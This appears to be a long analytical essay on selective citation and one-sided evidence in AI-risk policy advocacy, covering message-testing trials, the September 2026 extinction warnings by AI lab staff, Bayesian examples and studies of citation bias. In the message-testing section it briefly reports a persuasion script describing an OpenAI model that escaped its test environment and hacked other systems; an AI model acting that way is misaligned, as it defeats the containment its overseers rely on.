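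Ng didn't name the group, but his description fits a trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. Before running the trial, the group explained its purpose in a funding request on Manifund, a website where people seek money for charitable projects. It said polls showed that most people were worried about AI and wanted more regulation, yet few joined a campaign or put pressure on politicians. The group called this a "mobilization gap". To find out what might close the gap, it planned to tell people about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance and extinction, and see whether they then signed a petition or joined a campaign.

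The preregistered experiment included 3,467 British adults. Participants read about a harm, and the team combined measures of their willingness to act into an index. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction lowest, at 14. These scores rank the topics and don't show what percentage of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

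Ng was right that the group was not a neutral observer. It had told potential donors that it would advise at least two advocacy organisations on their messages, and had said in a 2025 essay in Waging Nonviolence, a magazine about activism, that its research could help a future AI safety movement. But it had also promised to publish its results openly, which a group planning to manipulate people would have reasons to avoid, and had warned that messages that work in a survey may not work outside one. Ng isn't neutral either. He runs a fund that builds AI companies, and in his letter he gives no figures to support his claim that the public has far too dark a view of data centres.

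His consistency test is a good one, though. A campaigner who worries about job losses, warfare and extinction can reasonably begin with the one her audience cares about. She fails the test if she thinks data centres do little damage but campaigns against them because they came top of the index. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expected a mass movement to depend on existing grievances about jobs, the environment and technology companies, and so to "paint with a fairly broad brush". Such a movement could end up demanding things its founders think are mistaken.

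A survey of which messages persuade people is also a poor guide to which messages they can cope with. In experiments on about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. Advocates therefore don't have to hide their fear of extinction to keep attention on immediate harms.

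Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a way to include both. In July and August 2026, the firm played messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment. The firm found that one sequence of arguments for safety guardrails worked with men and women on both sides. It starts with harms people already see, such as lost jobs and damage to children, then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and this was advice on persuasion, but a speaker who follows that order still warns about catastrophe.

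### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had given up his equity in the company, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

Current employees agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks said it could happen in the next few years. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Leahy and Alfour had asked for something close to this three years earlier. They wanted safety staff at the companies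 to say publicly that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of Lieu's bill, urged "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" because the country needed AI to flourish.

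House Republican leaders, however, showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and planned to bring up only a narrow bill on data centres before a six-week recess. One Democratic ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who had come to the lawmaker with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. The lawmaker still agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

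A week after Coxon's post, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no agreement on what to do. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers were no closer to agreement by 25 September. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill that month, but it has not become law.

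Candour about an alarming belief got Congress's attention quickly but lost the speakers some credibility, at least with one senior Democrat. Coxon's warning came two months after more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for pacing AI development, and the chief executives were calling for regulation in the same week. Nobody can therefore tell how many lawmakers would have acted without him, or how many thought less of him but didn't tell a reporter.

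There is other evidence that frank warnings can work. ControlAI's team of three talked to British parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than 100 of them, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. However, a critic of Alfour's called the evidence for this approach underwhelming, and an MP risks little by signing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 survey, covered 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power was 70%. Because they had chosen to attend, their answers don't show how a committee would respond.

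PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, warns its volunteers that people's first instinct may be to dismiss the idea of AI extinction as "crazy talk". It tells them to cite leading scientists and to stress uncertainty. This advice is tactically sensible, and stressing uncertainty is also accurate, since the scientists disagree and nobody knows the odds.

### What a belief tells the staffer

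The staffer can look up Hong's trial, and its results are evidence about AI and novices no matter who reports them. Hubinger's estimate is a belief. It is worth knowing because he studies the problem for a living, but the staffer can't examine any data behind it. Hubinger's colleagues agree with him, but that adds less than it seems to, because people at one company have probably read many of the same arguments.

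For the same reason, Alfour goes too far when he applies his rule to institutions. He argued that if staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, care mainly about extinction, it is bad that the institute's report on AI trends doesn't mention extinction. But the report's job is to present test results, so the staff's private fears belong in it only if they affected what the institute chose to measure. In that case, one sentence explaining the choice would be enough.

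The researcher's submission is different because she is recommending something, and the staffer has to work out what she bases the recommendation on. Omitting the laboratory trial would make her evidence on viruses look stronger than it is. She would look more moderate than she is if she left out her fear of extinction, and the staffer would not see how little the virus evidence matters to her. If she would still want limits on the most capable models after a large new trial showed that AI gave novices no help at all, the staffer is weighing studies that her recommendation doesn't depend on.

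She could tell him in a sentence or two that she would support limits anyway because she thinks AI may escape human control, and that this is her own judgement, which no experiment has confirmed. The ranking member would probably think less of her. A sceptical staffer might too, but he would know which of her arguments to question. In a document about viruses, she doesn't have to argue in full that AI could cause extinction, just as the campaigner for $15 doesn't have to defend $20 at every meeting.

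Being candid about her fears would not excuse her from reporting the trial either. Leahy and Alfour asked people to state their true beliefs about grave matters. She could do that by putting her estimate of the odds of extinction on the first page, and still not mention the trial with 153 novices.

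## What a policymaker can infer from one-sided evidence

A staffer who suspects that the researcher has left out evidence still has to decide how much to trust the evidence she included. In a simple case he can calculate this exactly, and the same calculation shows when an advocate gains by disclosing everything.

Suppose several teams have studied whether some risk is real. Each study has an 80% chance of finding the risk if it is real and a 30% chance of finding it by mistake if it isn't. The staffer has no opinion yet, so he starts with a 50% probability that the risk is real.

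### The same study, picked and unpicked

A study would find the risk 80% of the time if the risk is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. If only one study exists and it found the risk, the staffer's belief that the risk is real should rise from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%.

Suppose a researcher has room to cite one of five independent studies, and she will cite one that found the risk if any did. Each study has an 80% chance of finding the risk if it is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. From her citation, a staffer learns only that at least one of the five studies found the risk. The chance of that is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 if the risk is real and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 if it isn't. If he started at 50%, his belief should therefore rise only to 0.9997 ÷ (0.9997 + 0.832), about 55%. Her submission would read the same if the cited study were the only one available.

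If she reports all five, his belief depends on how many found the risk. If four did, that result is about 14 times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't (0.8⁴ × 0.2 against 0.3⁴ × 0.7), and his probability that the risk is real rises to 94%. If two did, the comparison is 0.8² × 0.2³ against 0.3² × 0.7³, and his probability falls to 14%. The table gives every case.

| Studies out of five that found the risk | Chance of this if the risk is real | Chance of this if it isn't | Staffer's belief after seeing all five |
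|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 4 | 41% | 2.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% | 61% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 31% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 36% | 2% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 17% | 0.2% |

An advocate with four or five positive studies gains by showing all her studies instead of only one, whether the staffer would have discounted the single study or taken it at face value. With three positive studies, she gains if he would have discounted it (61% against 55%) and loses if he would have taken it at face value (61% against 73%). With one or two, she loses either way. The staffer is better informed in every case when she shows them all.

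Disclosure mostly hurts advocates who are wrong. There is a 94% chance that at least three of the five studies are positive if the risk is real, and a 16% chance if it isn't. But even when there is no risk, an advocate will have at least one positive study 83% of the time, and showing only that study to a trusting staffer will leave him 73% sure that the risk is real.

Real studies are more ambiguous than this example, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not produce a clearly negative result. The calculation still shows that what a policymaker can infer depends heavily on how the researcher chose what to cite.

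### When silence should count against an author

The 55% figure assumes that the researcher had room for only one study. If she had room for all five, the staffer should be far more suspicious. An advocate with five positive studies would show all five, so if the staffer sees only four, he can infer that the fifth found nothing. He should then put the probability of the risk at 94%, the same as if she had reported the fifth study. Likewise, an advocate with four positive studies would show four, so one who shows three has only three, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number in the table. If the staffer sees only one positive study, he should assume that the other four found nothing and put the probability below 2%.

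Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does, and named regulatory decisions as another example. Any salesman can reveal everything, so none will accept a lower opinion of his product than full disclosure would bring. A buyer who understands how salesmen behave also won't overrate products on average. So if some salesmen did better than under full disclosure, others would do worse, and they would disclose instead. Every salesman's product therefore gets the same opinion it would get under full disclosure. Milgrom notes that the argument is essentially that of the economist Sanford Grossman, who published his version the same year.

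The proof requires conditions that a committee rarely has. The salesman can withhold data but can't misreport them. The buyer can check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", so he must know how much there is to report. Reporting costs the salesman nothing, and the buyer can take in everything reported. The buyer also has to know what the salesman wants and assume the worst about whatever is missing.

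Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. In the equilibrium he describes, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour, the salesman shows his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the unseen items are no better than the worst one shown. The researcher with her 3,000 words is in roughly the salesman's position. The 55% reader is like a buyer who can absorb only one item out of five.

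The staffer usually doesn't know how many studies there are. If he thinks the researcher is equally likely to have had one or five, a single positive study should raise his estimate that the risk is real to about 61%. (Averaging the two cases, he would see a positive study 90% of the time if the risk is real and 57% if not.) This is unfair to an author who really did have only one study, because her evidence deserved 73% and he discounts it for what other authors leave out.

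He also needs to know that the author is an advocate. If he takes her for a neutral expert, his belief will stay at 73%. If she met Pielke's condition that scientists be open about their role, and he also knew there were five studies, his belief would fall to 55%. That is the right average over all the advocates who could have sent him that sentence. But he still couldn't tell whether this one has four positive studies or two, and his belief should be 94% in the first case and 14% in the second. So openness about her role can keep him from being too confident on average, but he may still know much less than she does. Anyone who thinks an open campaigner need not mention the trial has to accept that difference in what they know.

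### Readers who trust too much

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious of silence, and experimenters have found that many aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it or stay silent. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback. The players who stayed silent expected this, and on average their guesses were accurate.

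That game involved concealment. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied selection, which is closer to what the researcher would be doing. They recruited 414 students in New York. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. One player saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and chose which balls to show the other player. The second player then guessed how likely the urn was to be red, and the first player earned more the higher the guess.

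When the computer had drawn only one ball, and it was an A, guessers put the chance of red at 82% on average. When the other player had picked the A from 50 balls, they put it at 64%. They adjusted for the selection, but not enough. Fifty draws from either urn will almost certainly include an A, so if every player had shown the best ball available, guessers would have learned almost nothing from an A, and the right answer would have been about 50%. Some players didn't show their best ball, which made an A slightly stronger evidence of red, but guesses in the 50-ball version were still about 10 points too high.

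Guessers misjudged blank messages and hand-picked balls by similar amounts, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common. When players had one ball, they sent a blank about a third of the time, and the guesser could at least see that something was missing. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, almost nobody sent a blank. A policymaker reading a submission that cites four helpful papers also sees no sign that anything is missing.

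A minority of senders refused to exploit this. When the urn was yellow, they avoided showing balls that would make it look red, though the rules allowed it. In the version where senders could show three balls out of 50, they made up 17% of senders. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who showed their best balls whatever the urn's color. The balls they showed were far more informative, but the guessers couldn't tell which kind of sender they had met.

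Selected evidence can be more informative than unselected evidence. An attentive guesser could learn more from three balls chosen from ten than from three balls with no choice, because a player who can't find three As among ten balls probably has the yellow urn. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) found a similar effect in theory when errors follow a bell curve, so long as the reader expects the selection. The actual guessers hardly benefited, though. The correlation between the urn's colour and their guesses fell from 0.62 with ten balls to choose from to 0.15 with 50. Three hand-picked studies can likewise become less useful to a reader as the literature grows.

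Authors may also overestimate how suspicious their readers are. In the experiment behind *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, players who could reveal two attributes instead of one disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected others to be suspicious of whichever attribute they left out, but the others were no more suspicious than before. The researcher might worry that citing a computer study without any laboratory study will look odd, but the staffer might never notice.

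Students in the urn experiment were still too trusting after 15 rounds, even though they saw after every round which balls the other player could have shown them. Staffers have more practice with one-sided evidence, but they almost never get to see what other evidence an author had.

Farina and colleagues considered what a regulator could do. Banning blank messages would achieve little where people select which evidence to show, because they don't send blanks. Requiring them to show more evidence helps if the reader has time for it. A regulator could also require a compressed format, like that of American food labels, though this loses some detail. In the example with five studies, "two of the five studies found the risk" fits any word limit and would lead the staffer to the right answer.

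### The case for one-sided advocates

None of this would matter much if somebody else supplied the missing studies. Suppose the researcher cites every study that found the risk, and an AI company cites every study that didn't. A staffer who reads both documents sees all five studies and correctly reaches 94% or 14%, although neither author was candid. He doesn't have to be suspicious of anyone, because he can count the studies on each side.

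Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when a decision maker can rely on what interested parties disclose. A well-informed reader who understands the parties' motives may not need competition between them, since unravelling can lead even a single party to disclose what it knows. For a reader who is less informed or less shrewd, competition isn't generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the reader's need for prior knowledge and suspicion. This is the best theoretical case for letting an advocate omit the laboratory trial, because competition can then protect the kind of trusting readers the experiments found.

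Advocates may also find more evidence than a neutral investigator would. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) makes this argument, and Beniers, Dur and Swank's *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) restates it. A committee can't easily verify investigators' information, so whoever hires them has to reward them according to what the committee decides. This gives a lone investigator little reason to look at both sides. If she finds one good argument for tightening the rules and another for loosening them, the two cancel out and the committee leaves the rules as they are, just as if she had found nothing.

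Paying one investigator to search for evidence on both sides can be expensive. Suppose each search costs her $10,000 and has a 40% chance of finding something, and she gets a bonus if the committee changes the rules in either direction. If she searches one side, she has a 40% chance of the bonus. If she searches both, the rules change only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so she won't do it unless the bonus is at least $125,000. Her average bonus would then be $60,000 for $20,000 of work. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, the second wouldn't improve her chances at all, and no bonus would be big enough to persuade her to do it.

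Using two opposed advocates costs less, an average of $20,000 for both searches. Each advocate earns a bonus when her search succeeds and the other's fails. This happens 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $42,000 covers the cost of her search on average.

This argument supports dividing up the search for evidence but gives little support for hiding the results. Beniers and colleagues assume that advocates can neither forge nor conceal evidence, so everything they find reaches the decision-maker. By that argument, the researcher may spend all her time looking for dangers and leave others to look for reassuring evidence. But she already has the laboratory trial, and the argument gives her no reason to withhold it.

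A defender could reply that a strict duty to disclose would discourage the search for evidence, because a campaign group that had to publicise embarrassing results might stop paying for studies that could produce them. That would be a loss, but the objection doesn't apply to a trial that other people ran and have already published.

### When the other side is an AI company

The defence of one-sided advocacy relies on opponents having comparable resources, and on readers being able to check the claims and hearing both sides. In AI policy, how far these conditions hold depends on the proposal.

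A company that would be subject to the researcher's proposed limits is a natural opponent and has ample means to find the laboratory trial. Beniers and colleagues point out that an advocate keeps searching after the other side has found something only if she gains from leaving things as they are, as a company fighting new rules does.

But some AI companies want more regulation, and one that has justified its safeguards by warning of biological weapons has little to gain by publicising the trial. A company that sells access to a closed model might even benefit from a proposal to restrict open-weight models, since the rule would bind its competitors. That would leave the developers of open models, or an academic with the time, to mention the trial.

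Evidence can mislead a policymaker more when allies each cite a different favorable study. In the five-study example, suppose two studies found the risk, and the researcher cites one while a friendly company cites the other. A staffer who takes both at face value will be 88% sure that the risk is real, but he would be only 14% sure if he saw all five. He may also feel safer believing it because the researcher and the company agree.

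The companies also have test results that nobody outside can check. A staffer could in principle treat unpublished results as bad news for the company, but that inference is sound only if companies stay silent mainly to hide bad news. In biology, they may also keep results secret for safety, so he can't conclude much from their silence. The researcher may feel entitled to be selective because the companies are, but if she omits evidence too, the staffer still won't see their private results and will be missing evidence from both sides.

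Even when an opponent takes part, a policymaker may decide badly. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled two parties who choose what evidence to show a court. In their model, letting the parties cross-examine each other to suggest that the other side was hiding something made the court's decisions worse unless there were suitable safeguards. An accusation of withholding can damage an honest party too. Iossa and Palumbo, in *Information provision and monitoring of the decision maker*, argue that appeals do more to keep a decision-maker honest when the parties themselves supply the evidence than when an independent investigator does. Parties to a policy debate, such as those arguing before a select committee, usually have no court to appeal to.

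Leaving out the trial wins an advocate extra support only if nobody else supplies it, and in that case her excuse that the other side would supply it was false. If the company does supply it, the staffer ends up with the same evidence as if the advocate had cited it, and the advocate has only saved a few lines.

That outcome is most likely in a private briefing, which resembles a hearing with no opposing side, where a lawyer must disclose adverse facts. The arithmetic supports the same rule for the advocate. If two of her five studies found the risk and she mentions only one of those two, nobody will be there to tell the policymaker about the other four studies, which would lower his estimate that the risk is real from 73% to 14%.

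## How selective citation distorts a field's literature

An author who leaves out a study can mislead people who never read her submission. A think tank may cite it, a journalist may cite the think tank, and an academic may cite all three. If she omitted the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, none of them will learn of it from her, and the academic's readers will see several sources that seem to agree. 1a3orn's complaint about "burning the epistemic commons" was partly about this. Nobody can read every study in a field, so authors rely on earlier authors to have cited fairly.

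### How one source becomes many

Suppose again that a study finds a risk 80% of the time when the risk is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. A staffer who starts at 50% and reads about three independent studies that found the risk should become about 95% sure it is real. If he reads three documents that all rely on one study, he should be only 73% sure, as he would be after reading that study alone. He has to check the references to know which is the case.

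In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two claims that researchers and international agencies have repeated for decades: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents that made these claims or were cited for them. Only about 1.5% of the cited sources contained original data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation chains ended in a document that had no data on the figure or never mentioned it. Authors cited one United Nations report at least six times for the 40% figure, which isn't in it.

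In about 9% of the chains, somebody also dropped a caveat, turning a hedged statement such as "up to 40%" into a plain 40%. In about 8%, somebody did the reverse, so the writers were probably careless more often than partisan. When Puy's team recalculated the shares from the available data, they got 18% to 50% for irrigation's share of grain production and 45% to 90% for its share of water withdrawals. The familiar figures may be roughly right, but thousands of repetitions had made them look far more certain than they are.

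### A belief about a muscle disease

Citation can also favour one side. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a belief held by many specialists in inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. They thought that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed the belief and mapped who had cited whom in support of it. He found 242 papers and 675 citations.

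Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence. Four supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. Authors had cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94% of the citations went to the four supportive ones. In the neglected papers, three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients between them and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients each had five or fewer affected fibres, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. All four supportive papers came from a single laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. That laboratory had also written two of the six critical papers. It never cited one of those two again, though it cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times.

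Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical findings. Other authors didn't mention them, while review articles kept repeating the belief. Greenberg measured how far the belief had spread by counting citation paths. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, while the critical view had only 28. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by one research group, and none of those reviews reported new data.

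Greenberg named the distortions he found:

| Term | What authors do |
|---|---|
| Citation bias | Systematically ignore papers whose content conflicts with the claim |
| Amplification | Support the claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews |
| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change what its findings mean |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it |
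| Dead end citation | Cite a paper that doesn't address the claim at all |
| Back door invention | Present conference abstracts as if they were peer-reviewed papers |
| Title invention | Announce an experimental result in a title when the paper reports no such experiment |

He grouped the last five under "invention". In one case of diversion, a paper had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and those three citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths. In a case of transmutation, authors wrote that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited them for the statement that the deposits come first.

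Greenberg then simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also cited the contrary evidence available to them. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities by the same measure that had identified the supportive ones. This suggests that the critical papers were obscure because authors had passed over them. However, Greenberg ran no experiments on whether the belief was true, and he studied only one claim, in his own specialty. He also doubted that every author was to blame, since those who relied on the reviews may not have known about the contrary papers.

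A later team applied his method to operations that remove bowel cancer after it has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that 51 follow-up studies cited one another heavily but only twice cited an article that questioned the operation.

### White hat bias

Researchers who think they are protecting the public may be especially prone to selective citation. In *White hat bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) used the title phrase to mean distorting information to serve ends that people may see as righteous. They suggested that zeal and anger at an industry might cause it.

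Cope and Allison looked at how later papers described two studies of sugary drinks and body weight. Both studies had reported some statistically significant results and some that weren't, so authors citing them could choose which to mention. According to counts quoted in Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?*, 84.3% of the papers citing the first study exaggerated the evidence against sugary drinks, and 12.7% described the overall findings accurately. For the second study, 66.7% exaggerated and 33% were accurate. Only four papers understated the evidence, all of them citing the first study. Cope and Allison found a similar pattern in how authors described research on whether breastfeeding protects children from obesity.

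American Beverage, the soft-drink industry's trade body, welcomed the finding in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. But industry-related research had a serious bias of its own. *Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research* (2018) found that the odds of concluding that sugary drinks did little or no harm were 57 times as high in industry-related studies as in independent ones. That estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 7 to 462, but even 7 would be a large difference. *Are All Conflicts Alike?* asks whether treating moral zeal and financial interest as equivalent makes company funding look normal. That is a fair worry, and researchers can continue to scrutinize company funding while counting their own side's misleading citations.

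Scientists eventually agreed that sugary drinks harm health, so here, as with second-hand smoke, people exaggerated the evidence for a conclusion that held up. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* describes a case that ended worse. Stanton Glantz, who did the statistics for the Helena study, co-wrote a paper reporting that vaping increased the risk of heart attacks. The journal retracted the paper after critics showed that many of the heart attacks had happened years before the patients began to vape.

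### How common it is

*Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx et al., 2017) pooled evidence from 52 studies of citation. Authors cited articles with statistically significant results 1.6 times as often as articles without them. They cited articles that reported support for their own hypothesis 2.7 times as often as articles that did not. At that ratio, if a field had equal numbers of supportive and unsupportive articles, 73% of citations would go to the supportive ones.

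Part of the explanation may be that prominent journals prefer positive results and people cite prominent journals more. One of the 52 studies found that the bias disappeared after adjusting for the journal's standing. Gøtzsche argues in *Citation bias* that this adjustment is a mistake, because prominent journals' preference for positive results is one of the ways those results attract citations. He is right for someone trying to learn what a field has found, since neglected studies are just as hard to find whatever the reason for their neglect. Gøtzsche also notes that the pooled analysis missed his own 1987 study of citation bias, even though three of the studies in the analysis had cited it.

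Citation bias varies widely in size and sometimes in direction. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found that trials showing a benefit from the clot-dissolving drug tPA received more than three times as many citations as neutral trials and nearly 10 times as many as negative ones. In research on the plastics chemical bisphenol A, positive studies were only about 1.5 times as likely to be cited, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* found that economists tended to cite lower estimates of the damage from carbon emissions, perhaps to make their own look more novel, while five journals favoured papers with higher ones.

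Neglecting earlier work can lead to avoidable deaths. Gøtzsche cites an analysis of streptokinase, a heart attack drug. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had established that it reduced deaths. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, many of whom went without a treatment already known to work. A separate review of 1,523 trial reports found that they cited fewer than a quarter of the earlier trials on the same question.

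A staffer who asks an AI tool to summarise the research may not avoid the problem. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that such tools draw on a literature that already favours positive results, and cites 2024 work which found that summarising systems could leave out negative findings. Newer models may summarise more carefully, but they can't report unpublished results.

### When policymakers are misled and no scientist errs

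In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner model the tobacco industry's strategy of circulating real studies that suited it. Scientists in the model choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works slightly more often, say 55%. They know only that the new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In every round, those who favour it try it on some patients and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Scientists who favour the old treatment learn nothing new from using it. Everyone who sees the results updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, the calculation the staffer used for the five studies. The simulation stops when everybody has given up on the new treatment or is almost certain that it is better.

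The model also includes policymakers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment, run no tests, and hear directly from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly. These results are all genuine, and the propagandist has no contact with the scientists. Yet in many simulations the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

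Suppose 20 scientists each try the new treatment on 10 patients per round, and the average study has one more success than failure. By chance, the treatment will work for fewer than half the patients in about 26% of these studies, so the propagandist has about five to pass on. Together, those five or so have about 16 more failures than successes. Under Bayes' rule, a success in this model raises a policymaker's odds in favor of the treatment by the same factor that a failure lowers them, so only the difference between successes and failures counts. A policymaker therefore has to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists before the evidence he receives favors the treatment on average. If he notices when the propagandist sends him a study he has already counted, and ignores it, he needs to hear from only nine.

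Policymakers are easier to mislead when studies are small or the options differ only slightly, because more studies then point the wrong way by chance. With 100 patients per study, about 13% of studies would wrongly favour the old treatment, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in 1,000 would. Adding scientists can also make policymakers easier to mislead if they still listen to the same number of scientists, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate helps the propagandist whenever his influence outweighs the scientists'.

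These conditions describe research on AI and bioweapons fairly well. The effects so far look modest or uncertain, several of the trials have been small, and a staffer may speak to only one or two researchers. But the model assumes that policymakers take everything at face value. Real readers discount selected evidence somewhat, as the urn experiment showed, so the model probably exaggerates how badly real readers would do.

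Selective sharing can slow learning even when the sharer has no bad motives. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything, and never faster. University teachers and people who write literature reviews also choose which studies to pass on, and their own beliefs influence the choice.

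In the model, policymakers who saw only selected evidence couldn't tell whether the person selecting it was right. Campaigners might reply that they would be selecting for the true side, and someone who passed on only the results favouring the better treatment would bring policymakers to the truth sooner. But someone who was wrongly convinced could do the same with the stray results favouring the other treatment. Policymakers' beliefs would depend on which side the selector had chosen, and the selector's own view might rest on reviews that other people had filtered in the same way.

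### A small field that funds, writes and reviews its own work

Small fields have fewer outsiders who might notice an omission. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* mapped research on whether swimming in chlorinated pools gives children asthma, and found that five of the six most cited authors worked in the same research group, so a reader could mistake their papers for five independent opinions.

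Some evidence suggests that AI safety is inward-looking too. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences to compare AI safety, which focuses on the risk of losing control of advanced systems, with AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the study classified researchers by keywords in their papers, and a shared paper affects how both co-authors are classified. It also covers only co-authorship, not funding or peer review.

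When funders, authors and reviewers overlap, they are less likely to catch one another's omissions. A reviewer who has read the same papers as the author won't notice the absence of one that neither has heard of. Funding can reinforce the pattern. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals that relied on the β amyloid belief, and eight of them contained citation bias or invention. The grants paid for more research on the belief, and the researchers could then cite it again.

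A funder can also bias a field without influencing anyone's results. Weatherall and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company finds scientists whose usual methods tend to favour its product and funds them to do more of the same. In one case, companies funded studies of whether certain heart drugs steadied the heartbeat, but not studies of whether patients lived longer. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, but they also increased deaths. A foundation that worries about AI could unintentionally have a similar effect by funding mostly people who test computer-based tasks, where AI has shown its largest benefits to novices.

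Members of a close group may also keep their doubts to themselves. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) simulated tightly knit groups with few links between them. A scientist could learn the truth from a contact in another group but keep acting as her colleagues did, so they never learned it from her. Michael Siegel says he lost his place on a discussion list after criticising other anti-smoking campaigners, which shows how a real group might apply pressure to conform.

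A reader can partly correct for overlap among authors. In *Authorship network bias in meta-analysis*, Rieck, Mupepele and Dormann (2026) developed a way to pool studies that treats papers as less independent the more closely their authors are connected. They warn that ignoring these connections can seriously distort a pooled result. Their method can't help with studies that the meta-analyst never finds.

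### Does a field need partisans?

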